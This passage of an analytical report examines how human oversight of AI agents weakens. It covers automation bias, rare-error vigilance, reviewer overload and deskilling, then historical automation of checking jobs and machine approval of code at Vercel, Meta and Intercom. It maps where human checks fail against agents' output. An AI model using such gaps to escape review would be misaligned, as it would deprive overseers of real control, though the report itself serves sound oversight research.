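In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the automated tests but broke one of the requirements. One program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

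They usually did check further, but most of the defects survived:

| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A log of their activity would have shown extra checking in 92% of tasks, and asking how confident they were would have revealed little.

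The catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and participants had nothing at stake, so 39% isn't a general catch rate. People may also trust AI less in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias (relying too heavily on automated output) and four without. All four used specialists doing tasks that fitted their work. So did three of the nine, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Over-trust is probably most serious where reviewers know little about the work or have no stake in it.

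The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

### Declining vigilance when errors are rare

People also miss things because they seldom encounter them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

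Epping and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the answer that is usually right. With such a bias, adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Because the average student missed more than half of the rare cells, a majority vote of seven students missed an even larger share of them than a single student did. Letting any single reviewer stop an item would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

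Dangerous actions by an agent are usually much rarer than one in ten, so the effect could be stronger when people check agents. But a command that deletes a database may be easier to recognise than a cancerous cell. Fatigue can add to the problem, as when Anthropic's paid testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

### Overload

An AI assistant can make a reviewer's job harder. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) compared how developers read code with and without AI assistance. The assistance increased their workload, whatever the size of the code. The researchers attribute this to developers having to understand the code and also compare the AI's account with their own. Developers who knew the programming language better read more efficiently without AI, but experience made no significant difference to the extra load from AI (p = 0.83).

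These results concern effort and don't by themselves show that people miss more errors. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), developers said that being accountable for AI's output made them put more work into verifying it, and one described going through results line by line. Checking carefully overloaded them, which threatens oversight if they can't keep up the effort or if their employer expects them to review more in the same time.

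### Loss of skill

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes a study that followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such software. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of cases before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study compared two three-month periods and was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall.

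A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Among the less experienced doctors, detection rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but there was no significant lasting change.

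Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss of skill may be temporary. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a similar loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The two studies leave it uncertain how much skill doctors lose and whether they get it back.

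### Saturation

Even alert, sceptical and skilled reviewers have limited time. Saturation occurs when agents produce more than people can properly read. Scrutiny can then fall without any rule change, because reviewers can spend less time on each item.

Many organisations would be at risk if reviewers stopped checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. A firm that used accuracy alone to decide how many reviewers it needed could easily employ too few.

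Programmers already seem to check less than they think necessary. *Agentic Fatigue and the Verification Gap* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. In the survey, 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it. Employers can also put pressure on programmers to generate more code with AI. Meta includes lines of AI-generated code among its performance metrics for engineers, according to a Harvard Business Review article excerpted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026).

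### Full checking with a quarter of the effect

One can measure the result of all these mechanisms with a simple product:

effective oversight = share of decisions checked × chance that a check catches an error

The second factor depends on time, among other things. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

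1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. Suppose that κ is 5 minutes, that 5% of an agent's work is faulty, and that one reviewer has eight hours a day to check all of it. The agent then starts to produce about seven times as much:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items per day | 60 | 430 |
| Share checked by a person | 100% | 100% |
| Time per check | 8 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
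| Chance that a check catches an error | 80% | 20% |
| Effective oversight | 80% | 20% |
| Errors caught per day | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Errors missed per day | 0.6 | 17.2 |
| Items approved | 96% | 99% |

Effective oversight has fallen by three quarters, although a person still checks everything. The firm would have caught the same share of errors by keeping the eight-minute checks for a random quarter of the items and not checking the rest.

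Ordinary adoption statistics would show no substitution, because the machine share is zero in both columns. That leaves no S-curve to plot or log-odds to calculate. The firm employs the same number of reviewers but makes seven times as many human checks, and the reviewer catches more errors per day than before.

The approval rate does rise from 96% to 99%, but it would have risen by the same amount if the reviewer had stayed as careful as before and the agent's error rate had fallen from 5% to 1.25%. To tell whether the agent improved or the reviewer became less careful, the firm needs separate evidence of how many errors get through, for example from a careful second review of some approved items.

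Spending less time on each check can also be sensible. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks less as the agent improves, and the share of work that goes out with an undetected error stays constant until checking is no longer worthwhile. But a reviewer who overestimates the agent, thinking errors are ten times rarer than they are, lets through up to ten times as many. With κ at 5 minutes, this can save about 12 minutes of measured time per task but add 33.5 minutes overall once someone has to deal with the extra errors.

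Replacing the reviewer with a machine doesn't remove this risk. Lijo had an AI model check short financial briefs, each containing nine figures. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief than when told the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

### Can organisations restore scrutiny?

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, which they expect to work best in combination:

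| Group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | People review related actions together, after software has made the mechanical checks |
| Behavioural monitoring | Employers plant known errors and watch for falling review times |
| Training | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
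| Role design | Reviewers don't gain from approving work and have no targets for output |

Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike tools that make them think harder. Some critics expect people to adapt to agents without monitoring or such tools, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents take actions, whereas a search engine returns results for the user to judge, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

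The evidence for the remedies is uneven. Most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks, as Dhanorkar and colleagues point out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people over-rely on AI less when asked to decide before they see its answer. This method suits decisions about a loan or a scan better than the hundreds of small actions in a coding session. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone.

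Better interfaces have so far made people faster rather than more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Speed would still help an overloaded reviewer. In the example above, halving κ would raise effective oversight from 20% to 36%, provided the reviewer didn't respond to the new display by spending even less time on checking.

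The evidence is better for giving reviewers practice on known errors. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled cell images for prize money. A third of the images people saw had known answers, and people learned at once whether they had judged those correctly. In every group, 20% of the other images showed cancerous cells. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

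Feedback seems to help programmers too. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the gain. Participants checked about as often as before but chose more useful checks. The effect of any one failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 50% of silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 9% when one correct task came in between. The 9% figure comes from 11 tasks by six people. If it holds up, planted errors would have to be frequent.

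Rotation has less support. The Norwegian trial suggests skills may return after a period without AI. But the Polish doctors were already doing some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those still fell. Rotation may therefore need long stretches of unassisted work, and employers would then lose much of the benefit of automation.

Making fewer but deeper checks helps only if someone chooses the right items. If the overloaded reviewer went back to eight-minute checks on a random 60 of the 430 items, effective oversight would be 14% × 80%, or about 11%. That is worse than skimming everything, partly because in Lijo's formula the first minute of a check catches the most errors. If a reviewer needed two minutes just to understand each item, skimming would catch nothing, while the deeper checks would still catch about 10% of errors.

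The case for deeper checks is much stronger if software can identify risky items. If the 60 items contained half of all the errors, effective oversight would be 40%, twice as high as with skimming. The other 370 items would pass with no human check, so the machine share would rise from zero to 86% even though oversight had improved.

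## How fast machines took over earlier checking jobs

The four views differ most over how fast AI agents could replace human checks, and earlier cases of automation give a rough range. Tennis line judges, mortgage underwriters, radiologists and flight engineers all spent much of their time checking something, and machines later took over some or all of that work. Telephone operators mostly connected calls, but they are a useful contrast because machines took so long to replace them.

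| Job | What the share counts | Takeover time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tennis line judges | Men's tour events where a machine makes the line calls | Under 8 years |
| Mortgage underwriters | Government-insured loans that lenders assess with software | About 7–10 years |
| Radiologists reading mammograms | Screening images read with computer assistance | About 7–11 years |
| Flight engineers | Airliners that fly with two people in the cockpit | About 23–38 years |
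| Telephone operators | Telephones on automatic exchanges | About 35 years |

None of these jobs has yearly figures as good as those for hybrid corn. Most of the estimates come from applying the log-odds formula to shares from two or three known dates, and the one for flight engineers also needs an assumption about how long aircraft last.

### Tennis line judges

A tennis line judge decides whether a ball landed in or out. From 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge a call, which was then settled using a camera system called Hawk-Eye. This was a mixed check, because people made every first call and Hawk-Eye was used only for the few that players disputed.

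With live electronic calling, the system makes all the calls itself. Al Jazeera's *Wimbledon to replace tennis line judges with electronic system from 2025* (2024) reports that organisers first tried this at a men's event in Milan in 2017 and used it more widely during the Covid-19 pandemic. It reached the Grand Slams, the four biggest tournaments, at the 2020 US Open. The News International's *Wimbledon replaces line judges with electronic system* reports that the men's tour decided in 2023 to use it at all its events from 2025. The share of the tour's events using it therefore went from zero to 100% in eight years, so the takeover time must have been shorter.

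The pandemic probably triggered the rapid phase by giving organisers a reason to have fewer people on court. The technology was ready by then, and a tournament could switch in a single step. Wimbledon tested the system in 2024 and used it on every match court in 2025. Before the pandemic, challenges had existed for about 14 years, and that division of labour between people and machines could easily have looked permanent.

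The ceiling on adoption is close to 100%. When Wimbledon announced in October 2024 that it would replace its line judges with an electronic system, the French Open was the only Grand Slam still relying on them. It is played on clay, where the ball leaves a mark that the umpire can inspect. The Australian Open and the US Open had already switched, and neither had gone back. Crowley (2025) reported for Reuters that Wimbledon had cut its line judges from 300 to 80, who assist the umpires and step in if the system fails. They now get little practice calling lines in real matches, so they may be less reliable when needed.

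### Mortgage underwriters

An underwriter checks whether a borrower is likely to repay a loan. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the dominant buyers of US mortgages for resale, released software that could do this check. Freddie Mac's system used new statistical rules from the start, while early versions of Fannie Mae's mostly automated the company's existing manual rules.

Lenders signed up long before they used the software much. American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* reported that 700 lenders were soon using Freddie Mac's system, but that it scored only a little over 1,000 mortgages a week, or about one or two per lender. Counting lenders would therefore have greatly overstated the change.

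The best dated shares are for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. In Inside Mortgage Finance's *AU Systems Take Hold in Government Market*, officials put the automated share at 29.9% in 2000 and expected 40% a year later. These figures imply a takeover time of 9.8 years if the ceiling was 100%, or 7.2 years if it was two thirds. Both estimates are rough because the 40% figure is a forecast.

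They fit what happened in the wider market, though. In 2003, about eight years after the launch, a headline in the same publication called automated underwriting "dominant". The share held by Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems was already levelling off, because many of the largest lenders had built their own. Two decades later, the two systems still had about two thirds of the market, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper by Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. Competing software therefore partly set the ceiling for these two products, so the ceiling for automated underwriting as a whole must be higher.

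Adoption began when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released the software, and lenders had a strong reason to adopt it because the two companies bought their loans. Adoption could then be fast because lenders didn't have to wait for old equipment to wear out and the software saved money. Freddie Mac claimed that it cut closing costs by $300 to $650 per loan.

It is less clear whether the software made better decisions. Inside Mortgage Finance reported in *GSE Underwriting Blamed for Weakening Credit Performance, Called Intrusive* that Mortgage Guaranty Insurance Corporation, then the largest private mortgage insurer, partly blamed the two systems for a rise in late payments. Because it paid when borrowers defaulted, the insurer had reason to look closely, but also to blame someone else's software. Lenders didn't return to manual underwriting on a large scale, even after the 2008 housing crash.

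These shares overstate how much of the checking people had stopped doing, because lenders' staff could still verify a borrower's documents or review applications that the software hadn't approved. In the terms used for agents, an automated share of 40% means a machine share of at most 40%.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to review. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998, but fewer than 5% of potential users adopted it at first, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. By 2002, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, had begun to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Detecting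 and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*.

The takeover time was about 11 years if the share was already 5% in 1998, or about 6.6 years if it was still 5% in 2002. So the approval made adoption possible, but the payment probably determined when it took off and how fast it grew. By 2016, over 92% of US facilities that offered digital mammography had a CAD system, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*.

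Unlike electronic line calling, CAD spread without removing the person. Radiologists still read every image, so the machine share stayed at zero. At most, CAD could replace a second reader, and a large British trial found that one radiologist with CAD performed about as well as two without it.

CAD did not make radiologists more accurate in everyday American practice. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a study by Fenton and colleagues of community clinics between 1998 and 2002, in which radiologists' overall accuracy was lower with CAD. A 2011 study found that CAD led radiologists to recall more healthy women for further tests without finding a larger share of cancers. Lehman and colleagues later compared 271 radiologists' readings of mammograms from 323,973 women, with and without CAD, and also found no improvement in accuracy.

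Some of the evidence is positive. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review of why clinics adopted CAD, cites studies that found higher detection rates with CAD, in one case by 19.5%. But a system that marks more areas will also cause more false alarms, so a higher detection rate doesn't by itself show better accuracy. The review also lists profitability among the reasons for adoption. CAD was costing more than $400 million a year.

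Most clinics had therefore adopted CAD before the largest studies appeared, and they didn't abandon it afterwards. A researcher looking only at the adoption curve would have thought the substitution was smooth and successful. Wide use of machine checks on AI agents would likewise be weak evidence of how many errors those checks catch.

### Flight engineers

On many early jet airliners, a flight engineer sat behind the two pilots and monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Pilots' unions also valued the engineer as a third person who could spot other aircraft and notice when a pilot missed a step.

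Manufacturers had been selling jets designed for a cockpit crew of two since the mid-1960s, but unions resisted them. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in 1968 and had to fly the model with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected when the US aviation regulator approved the DC-9-80 for a crew of two in 1980. President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the matter.

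The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) concluded that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety" on the DC-9-80 or on three aircraft still in development, the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. The decision removed an obstacle to the shift to two-person crews, which had started about 15 years earlier. In 1980, aircraft with two-person crews already made up about 24% of the US scheduled fleet and made about 42% of passenger departures.

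Later fleet shares are harder to establish, but one can estimate them from how long aircraft last. Suppose that airlines bought only two-person aircraft from 1981, the fleet stayed the same size, and the existing three-person aircraft retired evenly over 25 years. The three-person share would then have fallen from 76% to 10% in about 22 years, or by 2003. Two-person jets passed 10% of the fleet between the mid-1960s and 1980, which gives a takeover time of 23 to 38 years. Fleet growth would shorten this time, and continued deliveries of older three-person models would lengthen it.

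Unions and regulators influenced when airlines began replacing flight engineers, and the service life of aircraft determined how fast they did it. The ceiling on replacement was close to 100%, because manufacturers stopped designing airliners with a flight engineer's position. Engineers didn't return to two-person cockpits, although the task force wanted relief crews on flights longer than about eight hours.

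The safety evidence was better than in mammography, but still imperfect. The task force found that two-person aircraft had an accident record at least as good as three-person ones, but complained that the available databases were inconsistent and incomplete. A 1969 study by United and ALPA had reported that the third crew member spotted significantly more traffic and significantly more missed procedures than either pilot. Boeing's 1981 study favoured two-person crews. A critic at Western Airlines argued that Boeing had reached its earlier results by excluding accidents it should have counted.

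Both sides could be partly right, since a third person may catch some mistakes and cause others. Supporters of two-person crews argued that an underused engineer became bored and distracted the pilots. The task force preferred to protect the crew from distractions, for example by banning unnecessary conversation at critical moments. Pilots tended to trust whichever arrangement they were used to, so their opinions were weak evidence for either side.

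### Telephone operators

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889, and small independent companies began using it in the 1890s. AT&T, which dominated the US telephone industry, introduced its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why the switch to dial took so long at a rich, well-managed company that made its own equipment.

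The share of telephones on automatic exchanges rose unevenly:

| Year | Automatic share | Telephones counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 2% | Bell |
| 1925 | 12% | Bell |
| 1930 | 32% | Bell |
| 1940 | 60% | Bell |
| 1950 | 75% | All US |

Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010) gives the 1920 and 1950 figures, and the 1925 share is calculated from totals in Time's *A. T. & T*. A straight line in log-odds from 1925 to 1950 gives a takeover time of about 35 years.

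A forecaster in 1925 would have expected a much faster change. The rise from 2% to 12% in five years implies a takeover time of about 12 years, with automatic exchanges reaching 90% by 1937. The Depression and wartime copper shortages slowed the change, but Feigenbaum and Gross think they were too brief to explain most of the delay.

They give two other reasons. The first is that operators' work was connected to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped callers who didn't know a number and handled emergencies. To replace them, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, buildings, prices and accounting, and teach the public to dial. Callers in large cities were also used to asking for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a dial until someone thought of putting letters next to the digits.

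The second reason is that the benefits were concentrated in large cities. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and over a billion for 45,000. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, the savings from automation grow in the same way, so a town with 1/45 as many subscribers saves about 1/2,000 as much. By 1940, AT&T or another company had at least partly automated telephone service in 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample, but in only 7% of those outside the largest 500.

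AT&T had some reason to be cautious at first, because its tests in the early 1900s found that automatic equipment neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. The machines didn't match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s, when a shortage of operators and rising wages gave the company a reason to start. AT&T then had to replace equipment one exchange at a time, which limited its speed. Machines eventually connected all ordinary calls, a ceiling of 100%, and manual exchanges didn't return. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to complete the same change, and Australia from 1912 to 1991, so AT&T wasn't unusually slow.

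The number of telephone operators hardly fell for decades. The US telephone industry had nearly 190,000 in 1930, and the larger telephone companies still had about 192,000 in October 1960, according to the FCC's *Statistics of Communications Common Carriers* (1962). Meanwhile, the number of telephones grew from 20 million to 74 million. People still needed operators for some long-distance calls and enquiries, and growth in telephone use roughly offset the operator jobs lost to automation.

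Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that automation eliminated most telephone operator jobs in the cities that adopted it, and that ten years later former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Younger women did better, because growth in clerical and service jobs made up for the loss. If the same happened to people who check AI agents' work, national employment figures could look stable while many experienced reviewers lost their jobs.

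### What made some changes faster

Equipment explains much of the difference in speed between these cases. An airline had to replace an aircraft to remove a flight engineer's position, and AT&T had to rebuild an exchange. A lender or clinic could add software to its existing systems. Machine checks on agents are also software, so the shorter takeover times are probably the better guide to how fast they could replace human checks.

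Feigenbaum and Gross's distinction between isolated and connected tasks also matters. A line call is isolated because it answers one narrow question, and the match continues in the same way whether a person or a machine makes it. Approving an agent's shell command is similar, which helps explain how Anthropic could hand that decision to a classifier within months. A senior lawyer's review of a contract is more connected to other work, as the switchboard was. The review may also train junior staff, reassure the client and settle who is responsible for mistakes, and a firm that automated it would need another way to do each.

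Machines took about 7 to 11 years to take over checking in mortgage underwriting and mammography, longer than the three years in the earlier examples of fast change but shorter than the 20 years that Narayanan's forecast suggests. Individual organisations can change much faster than their industry as a whole. Wimbledon, for example, replaced all its line judges between one tournament and the next. Where a few suppliers control the default settings, as with coding agents, much of an industry can change almost as quickly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac came closest to having that control, but each lender still had to sign up and change its own procedures.

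### Single-pilot airliners and the problem of selection

In all five cases, machines took over most or all of the work, and people never took it back on a large scale. This is partly a selection effect, because jobs that machines replaced are easy to remember, whereas failed attempts may leave little trace. The selection favours completed changes, though not always fast ones. Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T because it automated so slowly.

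The move to single-pilot airliners, for example, has stalled. In 2021, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, began a project on whether one pilot could safely fly large aircraft that now need two. One option would leave a single pilot at the controls only during the less critical parts of a flight. In January 2025, EASA moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). Five months later, EASA's researchers concluded that with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two-pilot flights "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

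That finding means that supporters of the change couldn't meet the standard of proof, but it doesn't prove that one pilot would be less safe. The standard was easier to meet in 1981, because two-person jets had been flying for about 15 years and the task force could compare their accidents with those of three-person jets. Large airliners with one pilot have no such record, and airlines can't build that record without permission to fly them. The change would also remove the only other person in the cockpit who can notice a pilot's mistake or take over if the pilot collapses. ALPA, which once fought to keep three people in the cockpit, now argues in *Aviation's Safeguard* that there should always be two pilots.

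The median takeover time for the five cases here is about nine years, using the midpoint of each range. Changes that haven't begun have no takeover time, so this median, like any average, excludes them. Adding two stalled cases, counted as slower than all the others, would raise the median to about 30 years. The nine-year figure is a reasonable guide to how long machines take to replace a human check once they have started, but it can't be used to predict when, or whether, they will replace a check that people still make.

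## How fast code review is moving to machines

Machines have begun to take over one of the main human checks on agents' work, the review of code before it becomes part of a product. A few software companies let programs approve some changes in the first half of 2026, and by November GitHub and Anthropic were offering customers this option. Code review leaves better records than most oversight roles because the sites where programmers share code log each approval.

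### Pull requests and approvals

A pull request proposes a change to a shared body of code, called a repository, and shows which lines the author wants to add or delete. Colleagues can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it, and merging it adds the change to the shared code. Many organisations block merging until someone other than the author has approved the pull request and automated tests have passed. The approval is then a human check before an action, and the log records which account gave it, when, and for which version of the code.

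Programmers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble. The share of merged changes they later revert is a rough measure of how many bad changes got past review.

### Vercel's experiment

In April 2026, Vercel, which makes tools for building and hosting websites, reported that 58% of pull requests in its largest repository were merging without a human reviewer. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week, and every one previously needed a person's approval (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*).

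Vercel first examined its past reviews and found that reviewers had approved over half of the pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. This made the company doubt that compulsory review was preventing much, although, as with permission prompts, it doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention.

Vercel then had a language model sort pull requests by risk. Changes to payments, security, infrastructure or the way users log in count as high-risk, while changes to styling, documentation or tests count as low-risk. Any pull request that touches 100 or more files is high-risk whatever the model decides. Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

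1. The model labelled every pull request, but the labels had no effect. Staff compared them with their own judgement and spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions.
2. The model's label and reasoning appeared on each pull request, so that engineers could object.
3. Vercel's agent approved low-risk pull requests itself. High-risk ones still needed a person.

Vercel also decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times its usual level, if rollbacks of the live site rose above 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against the system. If the revert limit applied to the whole repository, it was loose, because the revert rate for low-risk changes would have had to rise from about 0.4% to around 6% before the overall rate passed the limit. But Vercel held the unreviewed changes to a stricter limit of 1%.

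None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review were reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 that engineers chose to have reviewed anyway. Two reverts are too few to show which group was safer. If both groups had the same true revert rate, both reverts would be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Still, the true revert rate for unreviewed changes was probably below 0.6%.

Whether that is low enough depends on the cost of a bad change. Suppose a review takes $20 of an engineer's time, the true rate is 0.6%, and a reviewer would have caught every one of those mistakes. Under the threshold rule, skipping review is worthwhile if a bad change costs less than about $3,300. A wrong colour on a web page costs far less than that, but a broken payment form could cost far more. It therefore makes sense that Vercel still requires a person to review changes to payment code.

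The headline figure of 58% is best treated as an upper limit on the machine share during the experiment. In the experiment, 671 of 1,184 low-risk changes (57%) skipped review. The share of all pull requests that skipped review must have been lower, because high-risk ones always needed a person. The 58% may therefore come from a later period or cover only low-risk changes. It also counts pull requests without a reviewer, and a pull request's author may have read an agent's code before submitting it.

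The average reviewer's workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, even though each author produced 46% more of them. Reviewers also raised security concerns on 27% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6%. They may have had more time for each one, but they could also use the system's warnings to decide where to look. Still, the only rollback linked to an incident came from a change that the model had marked as high-risk and a person had approved.

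### The stages of Meta's RADAR

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, May 2026) describes a much larger system, called RADAR. In a year, the number of lines in the average change at Meta had risen by 106% and the number of changes per developer by 51%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

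RADAR is a funnel, and a change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer:

1. **Source.** The system first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Simple rule-based edits can skip most later stages if Meta has already approved the rule. An AI tool that makes routine clean-ups needs a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts, and has a daily limit.
2. **Exclusions.** Some code always goes to people, including open-source code and code covered by US financial reporting law.
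3. **Risk score.** A machine learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, which is a failure in a live service.
4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code. It approves a change only if every part is of a safe kind, such as removing unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. **Merging.** The change must also pass automated tests. Changes written by software then wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them.

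Some changes written by people merge at once and get a human review afterwards, while those that meet stricter criteria need no human review.

Meta sets its risk threshold as a percentile of the risk score, so a threshold at the 25th percentile lets through the safest quarter of changes. The default is the 5th percentile for changes written by people and the 20th for those written by AI tools, or the 50th if the tool has a strong record. Each part of the company can choose its own threshold, and one has in effect stopped using the score for changes written by software.

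A percentile is easy to adjust, but it doesn't estimate how risky a change is. If Meta calculates percentiles from its current changes, a limit at the 50th percentile will always let through half of them, even if agents make the average change more dangerous. A firm that wanted to keep its risk constant would have to set the limit as a probability of harm.

By the time of the report, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. By then, Meta had relaxed a main threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and RADAR was approving 60% of eligible changes. Programmers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those it reviewed caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

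### Why these comparisons overstate safety

RADAR's changes would have a low revert rate even if its review did nothing, because the system selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble. Comparing them with all other changes mixes the effect of the machine check with the effect of this selection. The selection can even hide a machine check that does harm, as in this invented example:

| Changes | Number | Reverted | Revert rate |
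| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk, machine approval | 3,000 | 24 | 0.8% |
| Low-risk, human approval | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
| High-risk, human approval | 5,000 | 150 | 3.0% |
| All with human approval | 7,000 | 158 | 2.3% |

Machine-approved changes are reverted about a third as often as human-approved ones, the same ratio Meta reports. But machine approval has doubled the revert rate for low-risk changes, from 0.4% to 0.8%.

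Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. They write that safety stayed stable after the company relaxed the threshold, but they give only one revert rate for all 535,290 changes, so we can't rule out a moderate rise after the threshold changed. Their most useful evidence on this point is that experts reviewed the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. However, these were Meta's own experts, and they made that judgment with hindsight.

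According to *AI is approving our pull requests*, by the customer service company Intercom, over 19% of the company's pull requests merged with no human reviewer in April, and programmers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. The revert rates are grouped by who wrote the code, not who approved it. Intercom's reviewing agent also doesn't approve large changes, so its approvals cover an easier set.

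Vercel's comparison is better because both groups of changes were low-risk. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have picked the ones they were least sure about. The company would solve this by randomly selecting some of the changes that the machine was ready to approve, sending them to human reviewers, and comparing the results.

Such a trial would have to be large because reverts are rare. It would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. Vercel would need more than half a year to collect enough changes, while Meta could probably do so in one busy day.

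Even a good trial would miss some of the harm if it counted only reverts. Programmers may fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and code that works today may be hard to maintain later. If fewer people read the code, they may also take longer to notice its faults.

### From advice to approval at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic released a code reviewer made up of several agents that look for bugs in a pull request and check one another's findings. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, it was meant to make human review more thorough and wouldn't approve pull requests, because approval was "still a human call". The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using it.

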